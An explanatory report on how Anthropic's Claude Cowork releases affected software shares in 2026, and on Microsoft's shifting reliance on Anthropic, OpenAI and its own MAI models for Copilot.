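Anthropic's releases set off several sharp falls in software shares in January and February 2026, but the sector was already declining. Most of Microsoft's fall came on a single day, after quarterly results that raised other worries. Copilot Cowork did not stop the decline. Microsoft's shares were lower three weeks after the March announcement and recovered only in the second half of the year, when the company's cloud business was growing faster.

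### Why agents worried investors

Most business software companies now sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning that customers subscribe to programs that run over the internet, usually at a price per user. For example, a company with 300 employees using a sales records program at $100 per user per month would pay $360,000 a year. If agents took over updating the records and writing the reports, perhaps only 180 people would still need to open the program. The software company's revenue from that customer would fall by 40%, to $216,000, even though the customer still depended on its product.

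In Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, said AI tools let businesses do more with fewer staff, which threatens "the traditional model of charging per software user".

A customer might also drop a program and use AI to build its own. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* describes a case from December 2025. Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, wrote that the company had replaced Sanity, a paid system for managing web pages, with one it built itself. The change saved Cursor tens of thousands of dollars. Sanity's Knut Melvær replied that his company's product also helps people work together, which Cursor's version could not easily match. Cursor is an unusual customer because its business is making software with AI, and a hospital or an insurer would find the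 same project much harder.

Agents could also make it easier to switch suppliers. Many companies keep a program they dislike because retraining everyone on another would take months. If an agent operates the program, employees have less to relearn, so the supplier has less power to raise prices.

All of this would take years to appear in software companies' sales, but share prices can react at once because they depend on profits far into the future. In a common textbook formula, a company's value is next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. If investors want 9% a year and expect 5% growth indefinitely, a company expected to earn $1 billion next year is worth $25 billion. If they lower the growth estimate to 4%, its value falls by a fifth, to $20 billion, even if no customer has cancelled.

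This helps explain why good results did so little to protect software companies' shares. According to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Get Me Out’*, every software company that had reported by early February had beaten earnings forecasts, but investors were worried about the longer term.

### The first release and the plugins

Some reports attribute the selloff to the first release of Claude Cowork, and others to later additions. Software shares fell sharply after Anthropic released the product on 12 January, and again after it added plugins on 30 January.

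Shares in Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, fell 16% in the week of the first release, their worst week since 2022. Adobe and Salesforce each fell more than 11%, The Decoder reported, citing Bloomberg. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a large exchange-traded fund of US software companies, fell 6.4%, according to Asianet Newsable.

Few people could use Claude Cowork that week, because Anthropic at first limited it to Max subscribers with a Mac. Investors were therefore reacting to its implications for the future. Bryan Wong, a portfolio manager at Osterweis Capital Management, told Bloomberg that the news showed how difficult it was to assess future growth.

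Software shares had also begun to fall before Claude Cowork appeared. A group of SaaS shares that Morgan Stanley tracks lost 11% in 2025, and investors started 2026 by moving money from software into makers of AI chips and hardware. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) put the SaaS sector's loss since the start of the year at 15% by 18 January, which includes the days before the launch.

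SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) confirms that the plugins debuted on 30 January. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the company published 11 plugins that its own staff had built and used, for work such as sales, finance, marketing and customer support. The legal plugin reviewed documents, flagged risks and tracked compliance.

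Reuters reported these falls on the following Tuesday, 3 February:

| Company or index | Relevant business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database | Nearly 18% during the day |
| RELX | Legal and business information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal information | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
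| Microsoft | Office software and cloud services | 2.9% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies in general | 0.84% |

The link between the plugins and the fall in shares is fairly convincing for legal companies. Their shares fell furthest, on a day when the wider market moved little, and analysts at Morgan Stanley named the legal plugin as new competition for Thomson Reuters. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* adds that the plugin mainly threatened the company's tools for automating legal work, which it was counting on for growth, and that its archive of legal material was less exposed.

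The plugins were only one cause of the falls. Thomson Reuters shares had already lost nearly half their value in a year, and a Canadian bank had sharply cut its price target for them earlier that week. Some investors also sold shares in companies with little connection to the news. The London Stock Exchange Group fell 13% although it had no overlap with Anthropic's product, according to interactive investor's *AI software sell-off*. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager in Toronto, told Reuters that investors sometimes sell before asking questions.

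The plugins can't explain the software fund's January losses. The fund lost 15% that month, its worst since 2008, and 3 February was its sixth straight day of losses, The Edge Singapore reported. At least the first three of those days came before the plugins existed. Weak sales probably contributed, since only 71% of software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts by early February, against 85% of technology companies overall.

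### More releases in February

On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it promoted for financial research, among other work. *Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble* (Wolf, 2026) reported that by early afternoon in New York, shares in FactSet had fallen 9.1%, S&P Global 4.2% and Moody's 3.3%.

Many analysts thought investors had overreacted. Gartner said Claude Cowork and its plugins could disrupt individual tasks but were "not a replacement for SaaS applications managing critical business operations" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*). Dan Ives of Wedbush pointed out that large organisations can't move their established ways of working to new tools overnight.

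Security companies' shares fell next, after Anthropic announced Claude Code Security on 20 February. The tool looks for weaknesses in software and proposes fixes for a person to review. *The Claude Effect*, an investor newsletter by stonebridgecapital, reports that CrowdStrike's shares fell 18% after the launch, but gives no time period for the drop. That reaction now looks mistaken. By October, CrowdStrike's shares had at least doubled for the year, as companies spent more on security because of AI.

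The S&P Software & Services Index lost 25% from 12 January to 23 February. On 24 February, Anthropic announced plugins that connected Claude Cowork to products from companies it seemed to threaten, including Salesforce, Intuit, FactSet and Docusign. Software shares rose but did not recover their earlier losses.

Software companies' shares had fallen when Anthropic released something that might compete with them, and they rose when it announced cooperation. Coincidence could explain one such move, but it is less likely to explain several in the expected direction.

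Some companies whose shares investors sold in February now offer their data through agents. The London Stock Exchange Group, Moody's and Morningstar all had plugins in Copilot Cowork by June. An agent that writes a financial analysis still needs reliable figures, and the owner of those figures can charge for them. A company that mainly sells a convenient interface for a task has less to offer an agent.

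### How much of Microsoft's fall was about Claude?

When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, Kahn reported that the company's shares had fallen more than 14% since Claude Cowork appeared. This is accurate, but it can suggest that Claude Cowork caused the whole fall.

Microsoft published quarterly results after the market closed on 28 January. Azure revenue had grown 39% in a year, down from 40% in the previous quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was spending record amounts on AI and warned that a shortage of computing capacity would last until at least the end of June. Investors were also uneasy about how much future business depended on OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in customer orders.

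The next day, the shares fell 10% to close at $433.50. It was the largest one-day loss of market value in Microsoft's history, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) put the loss at $357 billion and linked it to the spending and slower cloud growth.

Without that one day, the fall Kahn reported would have been about 5%. The results also covered October to December 2025, so Claude Cowork, which appeared in January, could not have caused the slowdown in Azure.

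The dollar amounts support the same conclusion. The selloff of 3 February erased about $285 billion in market value across software, financial services and asset management, by the newsletter's count. Microsoft alone had lost more than that the previous Thursday. On 3 February, its shares fell 2.9%, close to Nvidia's 2.8%. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies use, so investors selling its shares were probably not worried about agents replacing its products.

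Fear of agents may still have made the January fall worse. A few years of heavy spending on data centres looks riskier to an investor who thinks Claude might take Microsoft's office customers than to one who expects its office business to keep growing. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 9% in February, according to Soni. Microsoft had no new results that month to explain the fall, but Anthropic had several new products.

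The timing is good evidence that Anthropic's tools caused quick, specific reactions, such as the fall in legal companies' shares after the legal plugin. It is much weaker evidence that they caused the six-week decline, because investors also learned about cloud growth, spending and software sales during that time. In *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, Olson (2026) treated the worry about Anthropic as important but conceded that readers might find it pointless to blame a market rout on one trigger.

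### What happened after 9 March?

Microsoft's shares traded at about $480 before the January results. A 14% fall from roughly that level would put them near $410 just before the Copilot Cowork announcement. They closed at $358.96 on 30 March, the day Microsoft opened Cowork to its Frontier program, according to *Stock Market Today, March 30* (2026). The shares rose 0.6% that day, but by then they had lost any gain from the original announcement.

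Microsoft's shares were back at $410.95 by 15 April (StockStory, 2026), but then fell again. *Microsoft's wild ride* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that the company had gained about $1.4 trillion in value since late June and was worth just above $4 trillion. It must therefore have been worth about $2.6 trillion, or roughly $350 a share, in late June, less than two weeks after Cowork became generally available.

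| Date in 2026 | Microsoft's share price | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | $433.50 | Quarterly results |
| Early March | About $410 (estimate) | Last days before the Cowork announcement |
| 30 March | $358.96 | Cowork opens to the Frontier program |
| 15 April | $410.95 | None related to Cowork |
| Late June | About $350 (estimate) | General release of Cowork |
| 30 July | Above $455 during the day | Quarterly results |
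| 14 October | Record high | None related to Cowork |

The turning point came on 29 July, when Microsoft reported 43% growth in Azure. Its shares rose as much as 17% the next day, their largest one-day gain in nearly 20 years. Fortune (2026) attributed the rise to investors' growing confidence that an estimated $190 billion of AI spending would bring in revenue. Doubts about whether AI spending would do so had pushed the shares down in January.

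The growth in Copilot seats that Microsoft announced that day may have helped. But the company had begun charging for Cowork only two weeks before the quarter ended, so Cowork can hardly have added much to those results. Investors may still have hoped for more from it later.

The rest of the software sector reached its low in April, more than 26% below its level in late January, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). The announcement of Copilot Cowork had therefore not ended the selloff for other companies either, and there was little reason to expect it to. If agents reduce the number of people who need Salesforce, that hurts Salesforce just as much whether the agents come from Anthropic or Microsoft.

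*Software stocks wrap up best month since 2001* reported that the software fund rose 21% in May, its best month since October 2001, after strong results from Snowflake and Okta. Despite that rally, Microsoft's shares were lower in late June than in mid-April, which suggests that its problem in the spring had more to do with its own spending than with a general fear of agents.

Software shares had their largest quarterly gain in six years between July and September, and on 6 October they reached their highest level since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% in March to 20.6%. Salesforce's shares rose 22% in one week in late August. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that customer losses were near their lowest level ever, according to Schwab Network.

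The recovery was uneven. On 22 October, *Adobe Jumps 5% as Beaten-Down Software Names Rebound Despite Risk-Off Day* (Moadel, 2026) still counted Adobe and Salesforce among the sector's "beaten-down" shares. Some of the best performers were security companies, whose customers need more protection as AI improves.

Good results in 2026 show that customers did not leave quickly. They are weaker evidence about the longer-term fear, because many companies buy software on contracts of a year or more and would cut user numbers only at renewal. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told reporters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat.

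### Does Cowork protect Microsoft or show its dependence?

Cowork gives Microsoft a way to earn money even if its customers need fewer user licenses. Suppose the company with 300 employees pays $99 a month for each of them to have Microsoft 365 E7, then uses agents to manage with 180 employees. Microsoft loses $11,880 a month in subscriptions. But it bills Cowork by use, so it could recover that revenue if each remaining employee used $66 worth of Cowork a month.

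At about $5 per medium task, that is 13 tasks per employee each month, which is possible but far from certain. Cowork revenue is also less profitable than revenue from traditional software subscriptions, because every task requires computing and some of the money may go to the model's supplier.

Microsoft's other advantage is that it already has the customers and stores their data. If it had offered nothing similar, some of those customers would have given their employees Claude Cowork. They would probably have kept Word and Excel at first, but employees would have started more work in Anthropic's product.

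The argument that Copilot Cowork shows Microsoft's weakness was strongest in March, when investors feared that Anthropic would take Microsoft's office customers and Microsoft responded with a product that could run only on Anthropic's model. Several leaders of the Copilot team had already worried in January that Claude Cowork was getting ahead of Copilot at making spreadsheets and presentations, according to a report in The Information quoted by Parekh in *AI*.

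Anthropic also gained from the arrangement. Copilot Cowork introduced Claude to large companies that might never have bought it directly, and each good result promoted the model. A customer who liked it could compare Copilot Cowork with Anthropic's own product and decide to pay Anthropic instead.

Microsoft depends less on Anthropic now that Cowork also runs on OpenAI's models. If Anthropic raised its prices or kept its best model for its own product, Microsoft could send more tasks to GPT. But Cowork still has no Microsoft model to do its main work, so Microsoft depends on two suppliers that also sell agents to its customers.

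## Why did Microsoft turn to Anthropic, and has it turned away from OpenAI?

Microsoft began paying for Claude in 2025 mainly because it handled spreadsheets and slide decks better than the OpenAI models that Copilot then used. Microsoft has not turned away from OpenAI. It owns about 27% of the company, recorded $10 billion in revenue from it between July and September 2026, and has moved some Copilot work from Claude back to GPT. But Microsoft no longer relies on one outside supplier, and it is building its own models so it can buy less from others.

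### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. The partnership gave Microsoft the GPT models behind Copilot. But until late 2025, the contract barred Microsoft from developing the most advanced kind of model on its own, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms of their partnership on 28 October 2025. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and valued its 27% stake in the company at about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but gained the freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, alone or with other companies.

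Microsoft's licence was still exclusive at that point and was due to remain so until OpenAI reached AGI. Six months later, on 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that ended the exclusivity.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Developer access to its models only on Azure until AGI | Everything on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
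| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel of experts confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of the revenue that the deal covers, according to a source whose account Quartz (2026) relayed from CNBC. The payments continue until they reach the cap, and the amount OpenAI owes does not depend on whether AGI has arrived.

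The amendment changed little for Copilot users, because a non-exclusive licence still lets Microsoft put GPT in Word or Cowork. It had a larger effect on Azure, which lost an advantage over other clouds. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

OpenAI had already been looking for other partners, and it did at least as much as Microsoft to loosen their partnership. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI arranged to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building agents that is unrelated to Microsoft's Frontier program. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the distribution deal but took no legal action, and two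 months later it agreed to terms that let OpenAI sell through any cloud.

### How Claude got into Copilot

In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot had too many bugs and was poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. According to Parekh, who draws on a report in The Information, Lamanna proposed to Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models. Lamanna recalled that this was "heresy" at the time.

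Althoff objected to the price, because the partnership let Microsoft use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Some colleagues also felt that a company should stick to its strategy, according to another account of the report, 凤凰网's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026). Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations in which Claude did better at the mathematics needed in Excel and made better-looking slides.

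In September 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Researcher and introduced Office Agent, which makes complex presentations and spreadsheets from short requests in Copilot's chat. Holmes, in *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems*, connected Office Agent's launch with Microsoft's hopes for Anthropic.

Microsoft was already buying access to an Anthropic model when, on 18 November 2025, it committed to invest up to $5 billion in the company. Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records.

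Microsoft's stake in Anthropic must be much smaller than its stake in OpenAI. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion that September. At that valuation, the full $5 billion would have bought less than 3% of the company, and at a higher valuation in November it would have bought even less.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026. Within days, product leaders at Microsoft, a new investor in Anthropic, told colleagues that it looked like a competitor to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Holmes in *Microsoft Moves to Respond to New Threats From Anthropic*. Two months later, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, built on Anthropic's technology.

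### Was Claude really better?

Microsoft's willingness to pay for Claude is the best evidence that it thought Claude was better than the models it could already use. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* explains that Claude ran on Amazon's cloud in September 2025, so Microsoft had to pay a major Azure competitor for access. A company has little reason to do that for a model no better than one it already has.

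The tests are harder to judge. McKay reported in *Microsoft is Bringing Anthropic's Claude to Office 365 Copilot* that Claude Sonnet 4 had outperformed GPT at automating Excel and designing PowerPoint slides. But the demonstrations that persuaded Nadella came from Lamanna, who wanted him to say yes, and the accounts of them include no scores.

It is also unclear how much of Copilot's later improvement came from Claude. Engineers found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better in Office when they spent longer reasoning about a task. In the spring of 2026, Lamanna made longer reasoning the default, and customer satisfaction rose noticeably in Microsoft's internal data, according to 凤凰网. The change applied to both suppliers' models, so the improvement can't be attributed to Claude alone.

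One customer's experience suggests that a better model was not enough to win people back. Nimesh Mehta, chief information officer of the insurer National Life Group, said employees found Copilot useless in 2023. A new test this spring showed clear progress, but most employees stayed with ChatGPT because of their first impression of Copilot.

According to Parekh, OpenAI's models had caught up with Anthropic's in this kind of office work by October 2026. The quality argument, strong in 2025, is therefore weaker now. That doesn't make Lamanna wrong, because Microsoft would otherwise have used the weaker model in the meantime.

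### Customer choice and bargaining power

Microsoft emphasizes choice when it publicly explains its use of Claude. When it announced that Claude would be on by default in the UK, it spoke of "offering choice between leading AI models", Constantin reported.

The reports of Lamanna's proposal describe an effort to fix a product that worked badly. The arrangement with Anthropic also gave customers more choice of models, which some need, such as those that can only use models that Microsoft hosts itself. But offering choice does not explain Cowork, which at first ran only on Claude. Most people who use Copilot in the Office apps now leave it on Auto, which lets Microsoft choose the model.

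Lamanna also had a technical argument against what he called "model monogamy". Engineers who build around one model gradually adapt their software to its quirks. For example, if a model often puts totals in the wrong row of a table, they may add code that moves them. That code would then misplace the totals if a new model put them in the right row. The longer Copilot depended on GPT alone, the more such code Microsoft would have had to rewrite before it could use another model.

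Being able to switch also helps in negotiations. Nadella had reportedly feared that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" if it relied too heavily on one partner, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026). In the 1980s, IBM let a much smaller Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and later lost control of the PC market.

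The evidence that Microsoft used Claude to get better terms from OpenAI is only circumstantial. Microsoft added Claude to Researcher about a month before the two companies' October 2025 agreement, so OpenAI knew that Copilot no longer depended on GPT alone. But both companies gained and gave up important rights in that agreement. They were also negotiating over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which gave Microsoft a strong position with or without Claude.

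The evidence that Microsoft has bargaining power over Anthropic is stronger. As OpenAI's models improved, Lamanna had Copilot use them for more of its automated work in Office. This showed that Microsoft, a large Anthropic customer, can move work elsewhere.

### What Claude costs Microsoft

Earlier reports put Microsoft's spending on Anthropic's models at about $500 million a year. By October 2026, Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot alone, according to Parekh. The two figures may not cover the same uses, but Microsoft's spending has clearly grown.

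$2 billion is about $67 a year, or $5.60 a month, for each of the 30 million paid Copilot seats that Microsoft reported in July. That is nearly a fifth of the $30 list price, and many large customers pay less than list price. Cowork's credits add revenue, but they encourage longer tasks that use more of the model.

OpenAI's models are "free" to Microsoft only in that it pays no extra fee to use them. It still has to pay for the chips and electricity that run them. The Next Web describes the arrangement as discounted access. The terms may also differ for the GPT models that OpenAI has run for Copilot on its own infrastructure since July.

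Suppose, using invented prices, that a Cowork task sells for $5 and uses $2 of Claude. If a GPT model on Azure could do the same task with $1 of computing, Microsoft would keep an extra dollar per task, or $12 million a year on a million tasks a month. That is why Microsoft would prefer GPT whenever the two models do equally good work.

Lamanna's teams built a router that uses a Microsoft model to find the cheapest model able to do each job well. According to 凤凰网, this noticeably improved Copilot's profit margins. Lamanna tells employees that Microsoft should be "the Costco of AI", after the American warehouse chain known for low prices.

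### "Reduce and ultimately eliminate"

Suleyman was blunter about the cost at Microsoft's Build developer conference in June 2026. The Next Web reported that he told Bloomberg Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and aimed to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". He called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said many people were urgently looking for alternatives.

Some large companies were already struggling with their AI bills. Uber had used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months and limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Suleyman said many people at Microsoft were spending millions of dollars on tokens.

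As an alternative, he offered MAI, the family of models his own group develops. Nadella had reorganised the company in March so that Suleyman could concentrate on this work. Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* described changes to the Copilot organisation and to what Microsoft calls its superintelligence effort. Lamanna took charge of Copilot's engineering around the same time. Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses* interpreted the changes as a step towards ending Microsoft's reliance on models from OpenAI and others, although Nadella had not said so.

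Suleyman had an interest in criticising Anthropic's prices because he was promoting a competing product. Lamanna has to keep Copilot's customers satisfied, and he has continued to buy Claude while reducing how often Copilot uses it. Both executives want to spend less on Anthropic, but only Suleyman has publicly set a goal of spending nothing.

### How good are Microsoft's own models?

Microsoft announced seven MAI models at Build, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which it said matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* points out that the claim relied on people's ratings. On the benchmarks published at the time, MAI-Thinking-1 was far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2.

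Suleyman said his group had closed "an enormous gap in six months", but acknowledged that Anthropic had released two more advanced models since Opus 4.6 and was still several months ahead.

A smaller model can still be useful if its maker trains it for one job. Microsoft said a version of its technology adapted for the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. The same approach could work for sorting email in Outlook, a task that is repeated millions of times and varies little. It would be harder to apply to an hour-long Cowork task that includes research, calculations and slides.

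In early July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun replacing some OpenAI and Anthropic models with MAI in Excel and Outlook. Nadella called the first results promising and said Copilot Chat and PowerPoint would be next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*.

The change was much smaller than headlines suggested. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's work. MAI was handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. Even 90,000 a week would be only one for every 333 paid Copilot seats.

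The Decoder warned that customers could pay the same price for weaker AI. Microsoft might also make MAI the cheap default and charge extra for Claude or GPT. Under Cowork's usage-based billing, a cheaper model could lower the customer's bill, but someone who pays a fixed price for Copilot in Excel would save nothing.

### GPT-5.6 as the "preferred model"

On 9 July, two days after that report, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 was the preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot across Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork.

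According to Quartz, Copilot may select GPT-5.6 when it suits the task, and users can choose it where a menu is available. The "preferred" label does not make GPT-5.6 the only model or guarantee it a particular share of the work. Copilot can still send simple requests to MAI and some slide decks to Claude.

Microsoft shifted towards OpenAI over the summer without dropping Anthropic. The announcement looked like a sudden reversal because Claude had reportedly become the default in several Office apps two months earlier. But "default" can mean either that a model is permitted or that it is the first choice. For example, the setting that Microsoft turned on for many European customers in May made Claude available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint but didn't require Copilot to use it for every request.

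### From October to December

Microsoft has also tried to reduce its own employees' use of Claude. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that Microsoft had planned to spend $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology for internal use, then cut that by a third and steered staff towards its own tools. This money appears to be separate from the $2 billion for Copilot. If so, Microsoft would still be spending roughly $2.7 billion a year with Anthropic after the cut.

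On 17 November, Microsoft released seven more MAI models and again emphasized price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. It also claims 98% of the quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price.

If those figures hold up in ordinary use, many programmers will accept the small loss of quality. The figures don't show that MAI could run Cowork, because writing code is a different job from preparing a customer meeting. Microsoft AI's catalogue still listed MAI-Thinking-1, the model from June, as its reasoning model.

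Microsoft continued to add Claude models to Cowork and will turn Claude on by default for many UK customers on 9 December, which suggests that it is not about to drop Anthropic. Anthropic is also buying another $4.3 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to documents it filed before its stock market listing. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) reported the purchase.

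### Supplier, investment and competitor

Microsoft now buys from Anthropic, owns part of it, sells it computing power and competes with it for office customers. It has the same four ties to OpenAI, but in very different proportions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | About 27% of the company | Up to $5 billion |
| Azure commitments since October 2025 | $250 billion | $30 billion, plus a further $4.3 billion |
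| Cost of models in Copilot | No extra fee under the partnership, but Microsoft pays for the computing it supplies | More than $2 billion a year |
| Competing products | ChatGPT and workplace tools | Claude Cowork, Claude Sheets and other office tools |

Anthropic launched Claude Sheets and other office tools in November, the same week as news of the UK default. Holmes reported in *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* that Microsoft had planned some of its November features to fend off products from Anthropic and other competitors.

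The investment in Anthropic does little to protect Microsoft if it loses customers to Anthropic. If a company with 1,000 employees canceled Copilot and spent the same $360,000 a year on Claude, a 3% stake would entitle Microsoft to only $10,800 of that money, even if all of it were profit. Microsoft would recover more if Anthropic ran the work on Azure, but Anthropic also rents computing from Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

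Copilot Cowork puts Microsoft in a better position because Microsoft keeps the customer and pays Anthropic for the model. Both companies benefit as long as the customers who use Claude inside Copilot would not otherwise have bought it from Anthropic, but once some of them would have, the companies are competing for the same money.

### Has Microsoft broken with OpenAI?

Microsoft's financial results show that it has not turned away from OpenAI. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported from its annual filing. Revenue includes sales that the customer has not yet paid for, and OpenAI's unpaid bills stood at $6 billion at the end of June. In the next three months, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from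 search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

The quarterly figure was about two-thirds higher than the previous year's average. OpenAI has therefore become more important to Microsoft as a customer while Copilot has come to rely on it less as a supplier. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) discusses an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes around 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. That revenue figure does not subtract what Microsoft spends on building and running the data centres that OpenAI uses.

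The dependence could still hurt Microsoft. If OpenAI struggled to pay its bills, Microsoft could lose a major source of revenue and see the value of its stake fall. Adding Claude to Copilot protects customers against a weak GPT model, but it does not help fill data centres that Microsoft built for OpenAI.

### A hedge or a stopgap?

The Next Web calls Microsoft's strategy a "three-way hedge" between its OpenAI stake, Claude in Copilot and its own MAI models. Microsoft's decisions since 2025 fit this description well. It bought access to Claude when Claude was better at office work, moved work back to OpenAI when GPT caught up, and used MAI for simple tasks where it was cheap enough.

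The hedge still favors OpenAI when the two companies' models are equally good, because Microsoft pays Anthropic by use but has already secured its rights to GPT. Anthropic's models have to be enough better on some tasks to justify the extra cost. They still seem to be, since Microsoft's Anthropic bill is more than $2 billion a year even with a router that selects the cheapest suitable model.

Having two suppliers does not fully protect Microsoft. If both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices or kept their best agents for themselves, Microsoft would have no model of its own ready to take over a long Cowork task.

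Suleyman's statement supports the third reading, in which Claude is a stopgap until MAI is good enough. His ambition is probably sincere, and Microsoft has a strong financial reason to pursue it. But so far, the bill for Claude in Copilot has grown, MAI handles mostly small jobs, and the Microsoft model promised for Cowork in June has not appeared.

Using Claude as a hedge would look much the same as using it as a stopgap until MAI could do Cowork's main work as well as Claude. At that point, Microsoft would keep paying Anthropic for some of the work if it wanted a hedge, so that it could switch back if MAI fell behind, but would stop if it wanted only a stopgap. Microsoft has not reached that point, and its executives may not yet agree on what they would do.

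The stopgap argument also applies to OpenAI, but on a longer timetable. Microsoft has less reason to replace OpenAI's models because it can use them without an extra fee, but its rights to them run only through 2032. After that, it will need a new agreement, another supplier or an MAI model good enough to replace OpenAI's.
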